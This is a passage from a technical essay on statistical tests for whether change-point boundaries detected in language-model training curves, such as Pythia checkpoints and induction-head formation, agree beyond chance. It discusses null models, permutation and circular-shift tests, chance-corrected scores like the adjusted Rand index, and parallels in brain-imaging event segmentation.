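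### How many checkpoints are enough

Published studies of training often use far fewer than 100 checkpoints. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 of the 154 available for Pythia-1.4B. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses 45 from a run of OLMo-2, another openly released language model. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) uses ten for each of three models.

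The table gives the chance that one random boundary matches any boundary in a set of one, three or six. The last column gives the chance that three random boundaries match every boundary in a set of three. I assume the fixed boundaries are spread out and away from the ends of the run. "All" means the windows around the fixed boundaries can cover every possible position, so a match carries no information.

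| Checkpoints | M | Set of 1 | Set of 3 | Set of 6 | All 3 of 3 match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.50 | all | 0.028 |
| 19 | 3 | 0.39 | all | all | 0.33 |
| 19 | 5 | 0.61 | all | all | 0.63 |
| 45 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.002 |
| 45 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.024 |
| 45 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | all | 0.094 |
| 154 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| 154 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.27 | < 0.001 |
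| 154 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.002 |

With 19 checkpoints, a single shared boundary is never strong evidence. If two detectors each return one boundary, the chance that they pick exactly the same checkpoint is 1/18 = 0.056, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. With three boundaries each, a full set of matches is fairly unlikely by chance at M = 1 but happens a third of the time at M = 3. With ten checkpoints, three boundaries can cover all nine positions at M = 1. The usual M = 5 is safe only on the longest runs, and even then a random boundary falls within tolerance of at least one of six boundaries 43% of the time.

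Van den Burg and Williams similarly checked the agreement among their human annotators against chance. For each series, they ran 100,000 simulations of five annotators who each marked a random number of changes, 2.3 on average, at random positions. The real annotators agreed significantly better than the simulated ones on 41 of the 42 series when agreement was measured by F1. The exception was a series with only 15 observations, where 74% of the simulations did at least as well as the real annotators. Series with 21 and 24 observations passed the test, so a short series can still be informative when five people mark nearly the same positions. When agreement was measured by covering, the real annotators did not do significantly better than chance on 11 of the 42 series.

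The simulation used the same average number of changes for every series, which makes the test too easy for some of them. On one series, annotators marked an average of 9.6 changes each, and sets of that size match by chance far more often than sets of two or three. Each random set should therefore have as many boundaries as the set it replaces.

### Step 256 and the formation of induction heads

*The Ignition Index* shows how much the choice of null model can matter. It found one boundary, at step 256 of Pythia-410M, in a curve that measures how abruptly linguistic information becomes readable from one layer of the network to the next. The study had predicted that this measure would jump when induction heads form. These are parts of the network that, after seeing "A B" earlier in a text, predict B when A appears again. Earlier work had placed their formation near step 2,000, and the study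 concludes that its boundary marks a separate, earlier phase.

The two events, at steps 256 and 2,000, are far apart in steps. But the study used 19 checkpoints whose spacing roughly doubles each time, so the events fall at the 10th and 13th checkpoints, only three apart. They would match with a tolerance of three checkpoints.

A match within three checkpoints of the 13th would mean very little. That window covers the 10th to the 16th checkpoint, which is 7 of the 18 possible positions, so a random boundary falls in it 39% of the time. The detector's minimum segment length of three checkpoints also rules out boundaries before the 4th checkpoint and after the 17th. The window covers 7 of the remaining 14 positions, so a boundary placed at random among them would match half the time.

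The gap isn't strong evidence for two separate phases either. The study tested only 200 sentences per task at each checkpoint, and it attributes the curve's peak at step 1,000 to a probable fault in the curve fitting. The boundary could therefore plausibly be off by a few checkpoints. The same procedure found no boundary in Pythia-1.4B.

The date of the other event is also uncertain. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) cites work that places induction in the Pythia models at about two billion tokens of training text. Xu's conversion table puts step 512 at about 1.1 billion tokens and step 3,000 at 6.3 billion, so two billion tokens is close to step 1,000. The gap is then only two checkpoints. A random boundary would fall within a tolerance of two checkpoints 5 times in 18, or 5 times in 14 with the minimum segment length.

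Different baselines give very different results for the original pair, steps 256 and 2,000:

| Where a random boundary can fall | Chance of coming at least as close |
|---|---|
| Any of the study's 19 checkpoints except the first | 7/18 = 0.39 |
| Any of those that the minimum segment length allows | 7/14 = 0.50 |
| Any of the full 154 checkpoints except the first | 7/153 = 0.046 |
| Any of the 143,000 training steps | 0.024 |

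The last two baselines make the events look surprisingly close, although the study presents them as far apart. In the first, which counts steps, the gap is 1,744 out of 143,000. In the second, which uses the full grid, the events are still three checkpoints apart, but there are 135 more checkpoints, all after step 2,000. These extra checkpoints lower the chance of a gap this small from 0.39 to 0.046, but they add no information about early training.

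Both low figures assume that a change is as likely in the last thousand steps as in the first. Networks learn much faster at the beginning, so under this assumption almost any two early events will look related. A more reasonable null model here makes a change equally likely in each doubling of the step number. Under that model, a random change has a 0.41 chance of leading to a boundary between the 10th and 16th of the study's checkpoints. This is close to 7/18 because the checkpoints are spaced almost logarithmically.

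More checkpoints help if they are in the right part of the run. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) could not determine from the public Pythia-410M checkpoints which of two early changes came first. In a smaller model with dense early checkpoints, most middle-layer units had become inactive on most inputs by about step 800, while the induction heads finished forming only between steps 3,000 and 12,000. For a similar reason, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000. At that spacing, steps 256 and 2,000 would be about 17 checkpoints apart. A tolerance of three checkpoints would cover only 7 of about 200 positions, so a randomly placed boundary would match about 3.5% of the time, and a match would be real evidence of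 agreement.

### Evenly spaced boundaries and no boundaries

Two other baselines need no random draws. One divides the run into equal parts. For three boundaries and 100 checkpoints, this gives {26, 51, 76}, which has an F1 of 1 against A at M = 5 and a covering score of 0.82. B, which is meant to represent a real detector's output, scores only 0.571 and 0.735 on the same two measures.

The perfect F1 is partly luck, because 26 and 76 are exactly five checkpoints from A's boundaries. At M = 4 only the boundary at 51 matches, and F1 falls to 0.333. The covering of 0.82 doesn't depend on such a threshold. It is high because A's stages are 20 or 30 checkpoints long, which is close to an equal split.

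Three random boundaries rarely do this well, with only a 0.008 chance of matching all of A at M = 5. A detector compared only with random boundaries could therefore look good merely because it spreads its boundaries out. The evenly spaced set, which divides the run into four equal parts, scores the same against B as A does, with an F1 of 0.571 at M = 5 and 0.857 at M = 6.

The other baseline returns no boundaries. In van den Burg and Williams's benchmark, this baseline, whose covering was 0.566, had an average F1 of 0.645 on the series with one variable. Only four of the thirteen real detectors had a higher average F1 at their default settings. Binary segmentation had the highest, at 0.698. As with covering, no detector was significantly better than the baseline.

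Much of that F1 comes from the benchmark's trivial boundary at the first observation. With this boundary, the no-change method has perfect precision, and its recall is one half for any annotator who marked a single change. Adding the same boundary would raise an empty set's F1 against A from 0 to 0.4.

The detectors may still be useful despite the lack of a significant difference. Van den Burg and Williams compared every pair of methods and corrected for the large number of tests, which could easily hide a modest improvement. When they instead tried many settings and kept the best score for each series, the top detector reached an F1 of 0.886, and some detectors did significantly better than reporting no change. But choosing those settings required human annotations, which training runs lack, so the results at default settings are more relevant here.

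## Permutation tests and the choice of null model

If B's four boundaries fell at random, they would match all three of A's at M = 6 with a probability of 0.044. This figure assumes that boundaries fall independently and that every checkpoint is equally likely, but few real detectors place boundaries that way. A permutation test rearranges the detected boundaries instead. Its null model is the rule for rearranging them, and for the worked pair a different rule raises the probability from 0.044 to 0.25.

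### The procedure

1. Choose the score and the tolerance M before looking at the results.
2. Keep one boundary set fixed and rearrange the other according to the null model.
3. Score the rearranged set against the fixed one in the same way as the real pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, or go through every possible rearrangement.
5. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of rearranged sets that score at least as well) / (1 + number of rearranged sets)

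The added 1s count the real set as one of the possible arrangements. If none of 99 rearranged sets matches as well as the real one, p is 1/100. Without the 1s, p would be 0, even though 99 draws can't show that such a match never happens by chance.

Ties must count as "at least as well", because boundary scores take so few values that ties are common. At M = 6 no set can match more than three of A's boundaries, so a test that counted only higher scores would count none under any null model. The formula that Siegmund and colleagues give for CoinCalc's simulated tests seems to leave out ties. It is one minus the empirical distribution at the observed number of matches, which excludes ties if the distribution is the usual cumulative one. Their binomial test includes ties.

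CoinCalc draws 1,000 random sets by default. If the true p-value is 0.05, an estimate from 1,000 draws is typically off by about 0.007, and one from 10,000 draws by about 0.002.

A permutation test is exact if, under the null hypothesis, every rearrangement is as likely as the real set. When the null hypothesis is true, a p-value of 0.05 or less then occurs at most 5% of the time, whatever process produced the boundaries. This holds whether the test uses every rearrangement or a random sample of them. A Monte Carlo simulation instead generates boundary sets from an assumed model, such as four boundaries drawn uniformly from 99 positions. It can use the same equation for p, but the 5% guarantee holds only if the model describes the detector correctly.

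In a narrower sense, a test is also called exact when it goes through every possible rearrangement instead of a random sample. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way for its test. The test's p-values therefore have no error from sampling rearrangements, but they still depend on the assumption that the rearrangements are equally likely.

### What each null model keeps

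A null model preserves some features of the boundaries and randomizes others. A small p-value shows that the preserved features alone are not enough to explain the agreement.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a small p-value argues against |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform placement | The number of boundaries | Agreement between independently scattered boundaries |
| Shuffled segment lengths | The lengths of all segments | Agreement that comes from having stages of these lengths |
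| Circular shift of the boundaries | The gaps between boundaries and their order, except at the ends of the run | Agreement that comes from the pattern of spacing |
| Circular shift of the whole curve, followed by detection | The curve's short-range shape and the detector's habits | Agreement that comes from smoothness, noise or the detector's settings |
| Detection on surrogate curves | Whatever the researcher builds into the curves, such as a trend | Agreement that comes from those features |
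| Detector A on one run, detector B on another | Both detectors' real boundaries, including their usual timing | Agreement that comes from a timetable common to all runs |

Uniform placement preserves the least structure from the detected boundaries. It can put two boundaries on neighbouring checkpoints even if the detector requires at least ten checkpoints per segment. Discarding random sets that break the detector's rules is an easy improvement.

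Shuffling the segment lengths keeps more of B's structure. B's lengths are 22, 34, 22, 12 and 10, and the order 10, 22, 34, 12, 22 would give boundaries at 11, 33, 67 and 79. No segment becomes shorter than the shortest real one. However, this null model is unrealistic if short stages usually come early in training, because it can place them anywhere in the run.

CoinCalc has a related option that draws each gap between events at random, with replacement, from the observed gaps. A has only two gaps between boundaries, both 30 checkpoints long, so every surrogate for A would have boundaries exactly 30 checkpoints apart. This option therefore needs more boundaries than most training runs provide.

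### The worked pair under a circular shift

A circular shift moves all of B's boundaries later by the same number of checkpoints. Any boundary that passes checkpoint 100 re-enters at checkpoint 2, since checkpoint 1 can't be a boundary. There are 99 possible shifts, including the shift of zero that leaves B where it is, so it is practical to check them all.

At M = 5, 40 of the 99 shifts give at least two matches, so p = 40/99 = 0.40. At M = 6, 25 shifts give three matches, so p = 25/99 = 0.25. Shuffling the segment lengths gives similar results:

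| Null model | p at M = 5 | p at M = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| B's boundaries placed independently | 0.30 | 0.044 |
| B shifted circularly | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| B's segment lengths shuffled | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| A's segment lengths shuffled | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The gap at M = 6 is large because a shift that aligns one boundary tends to align the others too. A's boundaries are 30 checkpoints apart, and B's spacing is roughly compatible. Moving B by 28 checkpoints gives {8, 20, 51, 85}, which has a boundary within four checkpoints of each of A's. This is a better match than the real B, which has one boundary six checkpoints away.

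The average number of matches differs much less, at 1.33 for a shifted set and 1.13 for independent boundaries when M = 5. But 18% of shifts match all three of A's boundaries, compared with 3% of independent sets, and 25% of shifts match none, compared with 20%. Matches tend to occur together under shifts, so matching all three is weaker evidence than it would be if boundaries were placed independently.

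The shift doesn't preserve all the segments. In the shifted set above, B's old segment from 57 to 78 is split between the end and the beginning of the run, and its old last and first segments have merged into one. These changes affect three of B's five segments, but they would matter little in a long series.

### Training is not stationary

A circular shift also treats all parts of the run as interchangeable, an assumption Waehner and colleagues call approximate circular stationarity. This is plausible for brain recordings made during a television series but not for training, because networks change fastest near the beginning.

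Suppose two detectors each return one boundary for a run of 154 checkpoints. Both always place it between checkpoints 5 and 18, inclusive, but are otherwise unrelated. Their boundaries fall within three checkpoints of each other 44% of the time. Whenever they do, 7 of the 153 possible shifts keep them that close, so p = 0.046. The test therefore rejects the null hypothesis 44% of the time, rather than the intended maximum of 5%, because both detectors find early changes.

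Waehner and colleagues shift whole recordings rather than boundaries. They studied networks that turn EEG (electrical recordings of brain activity) into lists of features, and measured whether pairs of networks represent the same moments as similar. Neighbouring moments in any such recording resemble each other. A shift preserves this resemblance, whereas shuffling the moments freely would destroy it and give a baseline that is too low. The choice of baseline matters in their results because the raw similarity between one family of EEG networks and a vision network rose with the size of the EEG network, but the shifted baseline rose at a comparable rate.

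This kind of shift joins the end of a training curve to its beginning. If the loss falls from 10 to 3, the shifted curve jumps from 3 back to 10 at the join, and the detector will probably mark a boundary there. Shifting the boundaries instead of the curve avoids this jump, although it doesn't solve the problem of early changes.

Surrogate curves can solve this problem because they can keep the trend. The researcher fits a smooth curve without stages to the real one, adds noise like the noise in the real curve, and runs the detector on the result. This is useful because detectors mark boundaries even on smooth curves. For example, the values 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 halve at every checkpoint and have no obvious stages, but a detector that must return one boundary and minimises the squared deviations from the segment means always puts it at checkpoint 2. Two such detectors would agree perfectly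 on two such curves, and a comparison with surrogates that have the same trend would show that this agreement is not evidence of shared stages. The method's weakness is that the researcher decides what a curve without stages looks like. If the fitted trend is flexible enough to follow a real transition, the surrogates will contain it too.

Truong (2026), who is not the Truong of the ruptures review, used a related control in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. Truong trained small transformers on modular addition, then looked for pairs of checkpoints from independent runs that would respond alike to a temporary change in training. Fifteen measurements of the network's internals appeared to improve the pairing by 16.1% over using only the loss and the size of the weights. Truong then took the part of these measurements that the loss and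 weight size did not predict, and swapped it between runs. In 30% of these placebo tests, the improvement was at least as large as the one from the unswapped measurements.

The same idea would work for boundaries. If two curves both partly follow the loss, a researcher could keep the part of one curve that the loss predicts, replace the rest with the corresponding part from another run, and run the detector again. If the two sets of boundaries still match equally well, the original match may come entirely from the loss.

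### Pairing detectors across runs

When several runs are available, the researcher can keep every boundary set intact and change only which sets are compared. The score is the average agreement between detectors A and B on the same run. Each rearrangement pairs A's boundaries from one run with B's boundaries from another.

Suppose each detector returns one boundary for each of four runs of 100 checkpoints, and M = 5:

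| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case: A | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| First case: B | 22 | 36 | 53 | 64 |
| Second case: A | 50 | 51 | 49 | 52 |
| Second case: B | 52 | 50 | 51 | 53 |

In both cases, all four runs have a match. If B's boundaries were uniform and independent, the chance of four matches would be (11/99)⁴ = 0.00015 in either case. There are 24 ways to assign B's sets to the four runs. In the first case, only the real assignment gives four matches, so p = 1/24 = 0.042. In the second case, all 24 assignments do, so p = 1.

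A p-value of 1 here means that the agreement isn't specific to a run, not that it is accidental. The second case would arise if the learning rate (the size of the training steps) dropped near checkpoint 50 in every run and both curves responded, or if every network really went through the same transition at that point. In the first case, the timing varies between runs and the two detectors follow the variation, which a common timetable can't explain.

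The runs must be interchangeable for this test to work. If they include small and large networks, and large networks go through every change earlier, matching a small network's boundaries with a large network's will usually lower the score. A small p-value could then reflect only the difference in size. Swapping boundary sets only between runs with the same size and settings avoids this problem.

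### How small a p-value can get

A permutation test can't give a p-value below one divided by the number of distinct arrangements. A's segment lengths of 20, 30, 30 and 20 have only 6 distinct orders, so shuffling them gives a p-value of at least 1/6, or about 0.17. At M = 6 the real A reaches this limit because it matches better than any of the other five orders, but no result from shuffling A could be significant at the conventional level of 0.05. B's lengths have 60 distinct orders, so shuffling B could give a p-value as low as 0.017.

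A circular-shift test over 99 positions cannot give a p-value below 1/99. With 19 checkpoints there are only 18 positions, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/18 = 0.056, and the test cannot reach 0.05 on a single run like the one in *The Ignition Index*.

A tolerance can further raise the smallest p-value the test can give. If a third detector returned the same boundaries as A, then at M = 5 all three boundaries would still match after any shift of up to five checkpoints in either direction. They would also match after shifts of 34, 35, 64 and 65, because A's boundaries are evenly spaced. That makes 15 shifts, so p = 15/99 = 0.15 even for perfect agreement. A score that depends on distance avoids this problem. Only the shift of zero gives a Gaussian F1 of 1, so p falls to 1/99. For the real pair, Gaussian F1 with σ = 5 gives p = 21/99 = 0.21, so the evidence from this one run remains weak.

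A large p-value from a single run may therefore reflect the test's lack of power more than disagreement between the detectors. Truong checked for this by adding signals of known strength to the data and finding how strong they had to be for the test to detect them. The equivalent for boundary sets is to test A against an exact copy of itself, then against copies whose boundaries are randomly shifted by increasing amounts. If the test doesn't detect a match even with the exact copy, the researcher needs another score, another null model or more runs.

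More runs help because the number of possible arrangements multiplies with each run. If three independent runs all had the boundaries of the worked pair, and the test shifted B separately in each, the chance of three matches in every run at M = 6 would be (25/99)³ = 0.016. If the test instead shuffled A's segment lengths, two runs would be enough, since the chance would be (1/6)² = 0.028.

This calculation is valid only if the runs are independent. If the three runs share a schedule and data order, and their boundaries fall in the same places for that reason, then they are nearly copies of one another and provide little more evidence than one run. Applying the same shift to all of them would be more appropriate, and would leave p at 25/99 however many copies there were.

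Truong's experiment had a milder form of this dependence. Each random seed produced two runs with the same initial network and sequence of training data but different weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Truong treated each pair as one unit in every permutation, so the 30 runs counted as 15 independent units. Boundaries within a run are even less independent than the two runs in a pair, because one detector places them all under the same penalty and minimum segment length. Five runs with three boundaries each therefore don't provide 15 independent observations.

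### Simulated annotators

Van den Burg and Williams used a Monte Carlo simulation, not a permutation test, to compare their human annotators with chance. For each simulated annotator, they drew the number of changes from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2.295 and placed the changes uniformly at random, excluding the first and last observations. The p-value for a series was the share of simulations that scored at least as high as the real annotators.

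The mean of 2.295 is the average number of changes a human annotator marked per series. Van den Burg and Williams explain that they did not know in advance which rate would make the simulation most realistic. Using one rate for every series assumes that an annotator who knew nothing about a series would still mark two or three changes in it.

This assumption affects what the p-values mean. None of the five people who annotated a series called "bank" marked any change, so they agreed perfectly. All five simulated annotators leave the series unmarked in only about one of every 100,000 draws, so the printed p-value is 0.000. If the simulation had used this series' own rate of zero, the simulated annotators would never have marked anything, and p would have been 1. The small p-value shows that the annotators marked unusually few changes in this series, but it provides no evidence that they can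 agree on the position of a change.

For series with many marked changes, the fixed rate can cause an error in either direction. Adding random boundaries produces more accidental matches, but it also dilutes the guaranteed match from the trivial boundary that the benchmark places at the first observation. Which effect is larger depends on the length of the series.

The choice of score can also reverse the result. For a series on unemployment in the Netherlands, p is 0.005 for F1 and 0.718 for covering, with the same annotations and null model. F1 allows a tolerance and computes precision against the union of the other annotators' changes, whereas covering requires agreement with each annotator individually.

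Circularly shifting each annotator's own set of boundaries would have kept the real counts and most of the spacing. This method assumes that changes are equally likely everywhere, but it doesn't require choosing a rate.

### Boundary tests in brain imaging

Brain researchers make a similar comparison. While someone watches a film, the pattern of activity in a small region of the brain stays similar for several seconds and then changes to another. A detector marks these changes as neural state boundaries. Other people watch the same film and press a key whenever they feel that one event has ended and another has begun. The researchers then test whether the two sets of boundaries coincide more often than they would by chance.

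*A partially nested cortical hierarchy of neural states underlies event segmentation* (Geerligs, Gözükara and colleagues, 2022) used brain scans of 265 people watching an eight-minute Hitchcock film. The event boundaries were the 19 moments that at least five of 16 other viewers marked. The scanner recorded 193 images, one every 2.47 seconds, and two boundaries matched only if they fell on the same image.

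Geerligs and colleagues calculated the expected number of matches by multiplying the two boundary counts and dividing by the number of images. For example, a brain region with 50 boundaries would match an average of 19 × 50/193 = 4.9 event boundaries by chance. They subtracted the expected number from the observed number and rescaled the result so that 0 meant chance. To test whether the scores differed from 0, they divided the participants into 15 groups of 17 or 18, found each group's neural boundaries separately, and applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether values lie consistently on one side of zero. Many regions overlapped with the event boundaries significantly more than chance, most strongly in parts of the frontal lobe and the anterior insula.

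The groups contain different people, but they all watched the same film, with the same 19 event boundaries. Suppose a region always changes state at certain moments in this film for reasons unrelated to events, and eight of these moments happen to coincide with event boundaries when 4.9 would be expected. The same coincidence would recur in most groups, and it would enter the Wilcoxon test as evidence up to 15 times. The test result is therefore good evidence that the overlap recurs in other viewers of this film, but weaker evidence that neural states and events would coincide in another film. Training studies have the same problem when they repeat a run with new random seeds but keep the schedule and data order.

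A circular shift tests the timing more directly. *Large-scale neural dynamics in a shared low-dimensional state space* compares pairs of participants by the share of time both are in the same brain state. It tests the average across pairs against 1,000 circular shifts of the state sequences. The shifts preserve how long each person stays in each state but break the link between states and particular moments.

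Geerligs and colleagues also compared brain regions with one another and found more overlap than expected for 85% of pairs. Because noise in the scans could affect two regions at once, they repeated the comparison, taking the two regions' boundaries from separate groups of participants. The pattern of overlap was similar, with a correlation of 0.69, which suggests that shared noise wasn't the cause.

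This is the same operation as pairing detector A on one run with detector B on another, but the interpretation is the opposite. In the brain study, the film gives all participants the same timetable, and the researchers want to know how the brain responds to it, so agreement that remains after the swap supports their conclusion. In a training study, a shared timetable is usually something to rule out, so the same result would be a reason for caution.

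In *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain*, Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the activity pattern in each brain region was changing at every moment, without detecting neural boundaries. They then modelled this curve in a window of about 20 seconds on either side of each event boundary that people had marked. A region passed the test if the model fitted better than one in which event boundaries had no effect. Activity patterns shifted about 12 seconds before the event boundaries in the anterior temporal lobe and about 4.5 seconds before them in parietal regions. Matching boundaries within a narrow tolerance would have missed the earlier shift. A training study could average one detector's curve around the other detector's boundaries, which would reveal a consistent delay without the need for a matching tolerance.

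The same study also compared human boundaries with those from two models that predict what happens next in a video. One model marks a boundary when its prediction error is high, and the other when it is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues smoothed the boundaries into continuous curves and found that both models helped predict the human curve, with t-statistics of 5.14 and 14.32. The 1,636 degrees of freedom suggest that they treated each brain image as an independent observation. But the smoothing spread each boundary over several images, so neighbouring values were far from independent and the t-statistics probably overstate the evidence. Circularly shifting the smoothed curves would have accounted for this dependence. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned the models to return about as many boundaries as people do, so the similar counts are not evidence of agreement.

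### Agreement that survives the test

Even with a good null model, a small p-value shows only that chance and the features the model preserves are unlikely to explain the agreement. The most common remaining explanation is that the two detectors were run on related curves. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) shows how close such a relation can be. The paper computes several measures of how predictable a network's next weight changes are, all from the same saved weights. One measure is the share of weights that keep moving in the same direction, and another is the cosine similarity between successive movements, c. Under a simple statistical model, the share equals 1 − arccos(c)/π, so a cosine of 0.5 implies a share of 0.667. The measurements closely followed this formula in 28 of 30 combinations of network and training method.

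If one of these curves jumps, the other usually will too. Two detectors run on them would agree far better than any shifted or shuffled boundaries, and the test would correctly reject chance. But the second detector would add almost no independent evidence of a stage. Swapping boundary sets between runs doesn't help either, because related curves also vary together from run to run.

Two curves can also jump together because of a single unusual checkpoint or a quirk in the test data. Computing the curves from separate test data removes the effect of a shared quirk, but an unusual checkpoint can still make both curves jump.

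Training schedule events are harder to separate from stages. A drop in the learning rate, the end of a warm-up period or a change in the training data can produce a jump in many curves at once, whether or not the network enters a new stage. Pairing detectors across runs shows that the agreement between their boundaries follows a timetable common to the runs, but rearranging the existing boundaries cannot show whether the schedule caused it. Testing this requires another training run in which the learning rate drops at a different checkpoint. If both boundaries move with the drop, the schedule is the likely cause.

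## Correcting scores for chance and for choices made after seeing the data

A permutation test measures how strong the evidence for agreement is, but not how large the agreement is. To measure its size, researchers rescale the score so that 0 is the chance baseline and 1 is the maximum:

corrected score = (score − expected score) / (maximum score − expected score)

The expected score is the average score under a null model. For the worked pair at M = 5, F1 is 0.571, and four boundaries placed independently at random have an average F1 of 0.322 with A. The maximum F1 is 1, so the corrected F1 is 0.249/0.678 = 0.368, a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A negative corrected score means the two sets match less well than random ones do on average.

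### The size of agreement and the evidence for it

Suppose two detectors each return one boundary per run in 100 independent runs of 100 checkpoints, and the boundaries match at M = 5 in 25 runs. Random placement would produce about 11.1 matches, so the corrected score is (25 − 11.1)/(100 − 11.1) = 0.156. This is weak agreement, but the probability of 25 or more matches by chance is below 0.0001. If there is only one run, a match gives a corrected score of 1, even though it would occur by chance one time in nine.

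The worked pair shows the same difference. The last column gives the probability that four random boundaries match at least as many of A's boundaries as B does.

| M | F1 | Corrected F1, maximum 1 | Corrected F1, maximum 6/7 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.490 | 0.590 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.571 | 0.368 | 0.466 | 0.297 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.774 | 1 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.857 | 0.698 | 1 | 0.156 |
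| 14 | 0.857 | 0.600 | 1 | 0.338 |

At M = 14, one version of the corrected score is perfect, but a third of random boundary sets would score as well. A study should therefore report both the corrected score and the p-value.

### Which maximum to use

Sets of three and four boundaries can't have an F1 above 6/7, so a researcher can use either 1 or 6/7 as the maximum. Using 1 counts the extra boundary as disagreement, which is right if the number of stages matters. Using 6/7 measures how many of the possible matches the detectors achieved, which suits comparing a coarse detector with a fine one.

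Geerligs and colleagues used both kinds of maximum when they compared a brain region's state boundaries with the event boundaries that film viewers had marked. For "absolute overlap", they divided the number of matches above chance by the difference between the number of state boundaries and the number of matches expected by chance. For "relative overlap", they replaced the number of state boundaries with the smaller of the two boundary counts.

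If a region has 50 state boundaries, and 8 of them coincide with the film's 19 event boundaries when chance would give 4.9, its absolute overlap is (8 − 4.9)/(50 − 4.9) = 0.07 and its relative overlap is (8 − 4.9)/(19 − 4.9) = 0.22. In the study, absolute overlap was strongest in frontal regions and the anterior insula, while relative overlap was also strong in early sensory regions such as the medial visual cortex, which have many short states.

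The same formulas work with a tolerance. For the worked pair at M = 5, relative overlap is (2 − 1.127)/(3 − 1.127) = 0.466, the same as the corrected F1 computed with a maximum of 6/7.

### The adjusted Rand index

The adjusted Rand index is the best-known corrected score for partitions. Its null model keeps each stage's size but shuffles the checkpoints freely among the stages.

For the worked pair, A keeps 1,250 of the 4,950 pairs of checkpoints together, a share of 0.2525, and B keeps 1,134 together, a share of 0.2291. After shuffling, whether A keeps a pair together has no bearing on whether B does. The expected Rand index is therefore the probability that both keep a pair together plus the probability that both separate it:

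0.2525 × 0.2291 + 0.7475 × 0.7709 = 0.634

The observed Rand index is 0.884 and the maximum is 1, so the adjusted index is (0.8844 − 0.6341)/(1 − 0.6341) = 0.684.

This null model suits training stages poorly. Shuffling could put checkpoints 1, 40 and 87 in one stage and their neighbours in others, but boundaries always divide training into unbroken stages. Neighbouring checkpoints therefore nearly always share a stage, so even unrelated segmentations agree on many close pairs if they have only a few stages. The set {11, 36, 66, 91} has a boundary halfway through each of A's stages, yet its adjusted Rand index with A is 0.350. The evenly spaced set {26, 51, 76} scores 0.756, higher than B.

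A researcher can keep the Rand index and replace the null model. If four boundaries fall independently at random, two checkpoints d apart stay in the same stage with probability (1 − d/99)⁴, because all four boundaries must miss the d positions that would separate them. Computing the expected Rand index with A from these probabilities gives 0.774 instead of 0.634, which lowers the corrected score for the worked pair from 0.684 to 0.489.

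The weighted adjusted Rand index proposed by Chavelli and colleagues probably has the same weakness. They expect it to approach 0 for random labels, but it keeps the standard correction for chance, which doesn't require each stage to be one unbroken stretch of training.

### How the null model changes the result

Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, derive the expected Rand index under two other null models. One allows any grouping with a given number of groups, and the other allows any grouping at all. Applying their formulas to the worked pair gives very different corrected scores:

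| Null model | Expected Rand index | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Stage sizes fixed, checkpoints shuffled | 0.634 | 0.684 |
| Any grouping into four groups for A and five for B | 0.650 | 0.670 |
| Any grouping of the 100 checkpoints | 0.934 | −0.76 |
| A fixed, four random boundaries for B | 0.774 | 0.489 |

The third model gives a negative score because a random grouping of 100 items has about 29 groups on average. Most pairs are separate in both groupings, so two random groupings agree on 93% of pairs. No one would expect a detector to return 29 scattered groups, so this baseline is irrelevant to training stages.

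The choice of null model can also change the conclusion on real data. Gates and Ahn clustered tissue samples from 35 cancer studies by gene expression and compared the clusters with the known tissue types. In seven studies, the clustering was better than chance under the usual shuffling model but worse than chance when only the number of clusters was fixed. In three studies, the opposite was true. Some of these reversals occurred even though the usual adjusted Rand index was above 0.4.

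They advise that the null model fix whatever the clustering method fixes. If the user sets the number of clusters but their sizes vary, the null model should also fix the number and let the sizes vary. They also recommend randomising only one clustering when the other is a known reference, and both when the data determine both. For stage detectors, the null model should at least keep each stage unbroken and respect the minimum segment length, which none of the models in their paper does.

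### Agreement coefficients for segmentations

Researchers who segment text use the same correction to measure agreement between annotators. Fournier and Inkpen adapted several standard coefficients, including Cohen's kappa, by using segmentation similarity, S, as the observed agreement. They calculated chance agreement from how often each annotator places a boundary. In the worked pair, A has a boundary at 3 of 99 possible positions and B at 4 of 99, so the chance term is 3/99 × 4/99 = 0.001. The correction therefore has almost no effect, and the coefficient is 0.929, the same as S.

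Fournier and Inkpen left empty positions out of the chance term because annotators choose where to put boundaries and leave every other position empty by default. But S counts those empty positions as agreement. If the chance term included them too, expected agreement would be 0.932 and the coefficient would be −0.036, which is the ordinary kappa for the worked pair. It is slightly negative because the two sets have no checkpoint in common and kappa gives no credit for near misses. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) uses ordinary kappa to compare repeated segmentations of the same text, and acknowledges that this makes its boundary scores too low.

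Fournier showed how much the blank positions raise the coefficients based on S. These coefficients ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 for five groups of students who had segmented chapters of *The Moonstone*. Replacing S with boundary similarity reduced them to between 0.18 and 0.40. The lower values are more believable, since some students placed boundaries several times as often as others. The coefficient based on S was high even for random segmentations that Fournier generated with similar segment sizes.

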